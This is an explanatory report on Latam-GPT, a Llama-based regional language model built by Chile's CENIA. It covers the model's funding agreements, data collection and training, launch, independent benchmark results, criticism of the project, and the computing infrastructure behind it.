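CENIA submitted the technical proposal for Latam-GPT in 2023. MinCiencia backed it because it fitted the National AI Policy, whose updated action plan favors models trained on Spanish and indigenous languages. The update came after the proposal, so CENIA's idea may also have influenced the plan. The ministry's support for Latam-GPT is a clearer case of it taking up an idea from CENIA than anything in the record of the policy itself.

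### The April 2025 agreement

The ministry, CENIA and the development bank CAF signed an agreement in April 2025. The ministry commissions the work, CENIA carries it out and CAF pays US$250,000. The ministry mentions no funding of its own in its description of the agreement. CENIA allocated about US$300,000, according to *LatamGPT Navigates the Gap Between Regional Aspiration and Market Realities* (Rivero, 2026).

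The agreement names four products:

| Product | Delivery |
|---|---|
| Report of an Interregional Committee | Committee not yet formed when the ministry wrote its handover report in early 2026 |
| Latam-GPT 1.0 | Launched in February 2026, available to download from about 1 June |
| Report on regional capabilities | No public copy known |
| Final technical report | No public copy known |

This is better evidence than the ministry's general statements about a "strategic alliance" with CENIA, because outsiders can compare the list with what CENIA has released. The comparison is limited because CENIA may have given CAF unpublished reports, and the agreement runs until an unspecified date in 2026. The ministry's summary also sets no quality standard for version 1.0, so CENIA could formally deliver the model even if it worked badly.

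The clearest delay is in forming the committee. The ministry planned to form it once four countries had signed up, and its own table shows four signed memoranda by 18 December 2025, but the handover report still describes the committee as a future step.

### What the ministry added

MinCiencia reports sending more than 20 official letters to ask public and academic institutions for data. Its table covers 16 public bodies, including the ministry itself. Fourteen allowed CENIA to copy text from their websites automatically, the heritage service was still negotiating an agreement, and the Finance Ministry had not replied on its own behalf. This permission removes a legal doubt, but it mostly covers material that was already public. The Health Ministry and two other bodies agreed only in mid-December 2025, perhaps too late for the model's first version.

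The ministry also signed agreements with other governments:

| Country | Instrument | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Memorandum | 22 April 2025 |
| Dominican Republic | Memorandum | 22 October 2025 |
| Peru | Memorandum | 22 November 2025 |
| Mexico | Letter of intent | 4 December 2025 |
| Costa Rica | Memorandum | 18 December 2025 |
| Panama | Memorandum | 5 February 2026 |
| Colombia | Memorandum | 10 February 2026, marked "possible" |

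Most of these came in the four months before the launch, so they probably gave the project more political backing than data. The 41 formal agreements on data and technical cooperation with institutions in the region matter more for the model's content. Another 30 were in preparation and seven were inactive.

### How CENIA built the model

CENIA took a finished model from the US company Meta's Llama family and trained it further on regional text, a process called continued pretraining. The ministry says the base model was Llama 3.3 and mentions versions with 50 to 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. The model card, the developers' published description of the model, instead lists Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, according to a copy reposted by a user called StudioRose95 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The released model's name,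 Llama-3.1-70B-LatamGPT-SFT-1.0, also includes 3.1, so the ministry is probably wrong about the version.

Meta's Llama 3.1 Community License governs the use of Latam-GPT. Anyone can download the model, and CENIA intends it for both research and commercial use.

CENIA collected 18 terabytes of text, according to MinCiencia, or about 4.5 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) before filtering. The text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and from other open sources and partner institutions. CENIA removed duplicates, personal details and prohibited content, identified each text's language, topic and country, and scored its quality. The model card lists a final training set of about 297 billion tokens. If all of those tokens came from the same collection, CENIA used about 7% of what it had gathered.

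Spanish accounted for 46.9% of the computing, English 28.5%, Portuguese 22.1% and computer code 2.6%. The ministry reports these as shares of computing rather than of text, though the two should be close. Texts on indigenous peoples, the arts, the media and sports remained scarce even after CENIA looked for more.

Florez (2026), in *Latam GPT*, a set of slides by the head of the pretraining team, describes two phases. The model first read 240 billion tokens of general text and then 60 billion of higher-quality text and questions with answers. A standard formula gives the computing required:

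operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × 70 billion × 300 billion ≈ 1.26 × 10²³

Florez estimates the training run at six days on 128 H200 processors, high-end Nvidia chips for AI, at a cost of US$360,000. Training a model of the same size from scratch on two trillion tokens would take 39 days and cost US$1.2 million. Six days looks too optimistic, since each processor would have to work at about twice its rated peak for the 16-bit arithmetic normally used in such training. At 40% of that peak, a more usual rate, the run would take about four weeks. The US$360,000 estimate is more plausible and equals about two-thirds of the US$550,000 from CENIA and CAF.

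CENIA then trained the model on examples of good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. It had opened a chat platform, Copuchat, to gather conversations from Latin American users with their informed consent. The ministry expected these conversations to be used for both fine-tuning and later training on people's preferences. Florez also lists preference training, but the model card for version 1.0 describes only supervised fine-tuning, so the released model probably did not have this training.

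The project's ethics review covered 114 documented cases from the international literature and identified 22 risks relevant to language models. It led to preliminary guidelines on data, licensing, prohibited content and audits. The model card does not list the 22 risks or report any safety tests. It leaves filters and monitoring to those who build on the model, and advises against using the model in health, education, justice and other sensitive areas without extra controls. Public services are among the main uses the ministry intended, so much of the safety work would fall to the agencies that adopt the model.

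### Launch and release

President Gabriel Boric presented Latam-GPT in Santiago on 10 February 2026, the planned date and about a month before he left office. AFP's *Latam-GPT* (2026) quotes him as saying that it made the region "an active and sovereign player in the economy of the future". The first version was originally scheduled for September 2025, according to Latin America Reports' *Latam GPT*.

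The public could not yet download the model in February. In March, *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (Karmim, Pino and colleagues, 2026) left Latam-GPT's row in its results empty pending the official release, although two of its authors were affiliated with CENIA. The hosting service Featherless dates *Llama-3.1-70B-LatamGPT-SFT-1.0* (2026) to 29 May, while other accounts give 1 June. CENIA released the model without test scores and promised a technical report and the training data "soon".

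Actual users are hard to find. Around July, Latam-GPT's Hugging Face page showed 891 downloads, a figure that normally covers the past month. That count can include tests and automated copies, and it misses people who use the model through a hosting service. The page also listed a discussion of a bug that made the model repeat one word endlessly when programs called it over the internet. The model needs about 140 gigabytes of processor memory, which requires several expensive chips, so few schools or town councils could run it themselves.

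Microsoft and CENIA signed a two-year memorandum in October 2026, according to TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026). In the first phase, Microsoft is providing US$250,000 in credits for Azure, its cloud service, until February 2027. CAF contributed the same amount, but CENIA can spend Microsoft's credits only on Azure. The partners plan case studies in education, public services and health. TeleSemana notes that the agreement has not yet produced a finished application for companies or users.

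A second version is still only a plan. The outgoing ministry recommended designing one with more data and new types of input, and Florez has proposed in slides a model that also handles images. It is also unclear whether the new government supports the project. CENIA's memorandum with Microsoft does not include the ministry, so it shows that the project has survived the change of government but not that the ministry still backs it.

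### How well it works

The lack of official scores led Vladimir Araujo, a language-model researcher, to test the model himself. He reports the results in *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn't)* (2026). He is independent of the project but not a stranger to it, having written a 2021 paper with CENIA's director, Álvaro Soto. He compared Latam-GPT with Meta's own chat version of the same base model and with two newer models less than half its size, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6. All the tests were in Spanish:

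| Test | Latam-GPT 70B | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO: regional culture, 104,847 questions | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| Trueque: regional culture, 500 questions | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 46.0 |
| MMLU-ProX: academic subjects | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| MGSM: school mathematics | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |
| EQ-Bench: understanding emotions | 69.0 | 75.4 | 78.1 | 77.7 |
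| HeadQA: medical exams | 51.2 | 50.4 | invalid | 52.0 |

Latam-GPT's lead over Llama on CHOCLO is small, but the test has so many questions that the lead is unlikely to be chance. On Trueque, the difference is 13 questions out of 500, which could easily be luck, and Gemma beats both models. CENIA made both the model and the two cultural tests. It built CHOCLO from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and took Trueque's questions from Copuchat. If it also tuned the model on Copuchat conversations, Trueque would favor Latam-GPT.

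The losses elsewhere are much larger than the gains. Araujo suspects "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new material, but could not prove it without the version from before fine-tuning. Florez's slides provide part of the missing evidence, showing that accuracy on MMLU, a common test of general knowledge, fell from 73% to 63% during continued pretraining. The team experimented with gentler training settings and with mixing science material back in. Fine-tuning may explain some of the remaining gap, since Meta's chat version was tuned separately.

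The problem CENIA set out to solve is real. Karmim and colleagues tested models with more than 23,000 multiple-choice questions on Latin American culture and a similar set on Spain. Every model they tested in Spanish did better on Spain. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from the same family as Latam-GPT's base model, scored 76.0% on Spain and 69.2% on Spanish-speaking Latin America. The gap was only 2.2 points for Mistral-large, a much stronger model, so general progress in language models may close much of the gap without a regional model.

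### Criticism and CENIA's answers

Rivero, a communication researcher in Argentina, argues that US$550,000 is tiny beside the billions that US and Chinese companies spend, and that those companies could cheaply adapt their own models to the region. He also doubts that governments will stay committed, citing a South American fiber-optic network that was announced in 2009 and never built. Soto, in a Wired interview that Rivero quotes, answers that large foreign models focus on other countries' needs. If asked for an example for a school lesson, he said, such a model would probably talk about George Washington. He also wants Latin American researchers to have a model they can study from the inside. This second reason holds up better against Rivero's objection about spending, because it doesn't require Latam-GPT to outperform other models. Rivero himself sees the project's main value in training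 people and building research networks.

Another objection concerns LatamGPT's description of the model as "built entirely in the region". In *Local Knowledge at a Price*, Araujo accepts this for the data collection and training, but points out that the model began as Meta's. It also depended on Amazon's cloud for its early training and now runs on Microsoft's. Starting from Meta's model saved about US$840,000, more than the whole initial budget, and Florez defends the choice with the advice "Reuse, do not re-train". But he also warns that whoever owns the models will capture the gains from AI while everyone else pays rent. By that standard, Latam-GPT gives the region only partial independence.

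Coverage of indigenous languages falls short of the policy the ministry used to justify the project. Araujo describes the training text as including them, but the model card lists only Spanish, Portuguese and English as supported languages. The card mentions indigenous peoples as a topic, which does not mean the training data includes text in their languages. CENIA has responded that this is a first version, and bne IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty* reported plans at the launch to add more languages later.

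Araujo's most serious criticism is that a model adapted from a 2024 base inherits that base's limits, and newer models overtake it within months. He thinks the data and the cultural tests will outlast the model, since developers could use them to improve any system. Florez's slides contain a partial answer. Regional names and dialect words are so rare on the web that models learn little about them unless someone deliberately adds more such text. This is a good argument for collecting the data, but it is an equally good one for sharing it with other developers. CENIA has released the tests, but the model card still listed the training data as forthcoming.

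### Computing power

CENIA did Latam-GPT's preliminary training on Amazon Web Services, in coordination with Data Observatory, a Chilean data organization. The ministry planned a gradual move to a computing center with 96 H200 processors, in 12 groups, at the University of Tarapacá in the northern city of Arica. Rivero puts the university's investment at US$10 million, about 18 times the model's initial budget. By Florez's method, the center could repeat the first version's training in eight days, or in five to six weeks at a more realistic speed.

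The center was not yet operating when the ministry wrote its handover report in early 2026, and it is unclear whether it has opened since. Latam-GPT was running on Azure in October 2026, so the center had not replaced foreign cloud services by then.

The other possible source of domestic computing is SCAI-Lab, a supercomputing laboratory led by the Universidad de Chile with CENIA, the University of Tarapacá and more than 60 other institutions. In April 2025, it won one of two awards in a contest run by CORFO and the ministry. The contest offered up to US$7 million per project, funded by payments that the mining company SQM makes under its contract for the Atacama salt flat. Winners must reserve at least 10% of their capacity for the public sector. SCAI-Lab expected to serve more than 700 projects in its first year.

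When the government's term ended in March 2026, neither winner had received money or started work. MinCiencia left the next steps to the next administration, and it is not clear whether the award has since been paid.
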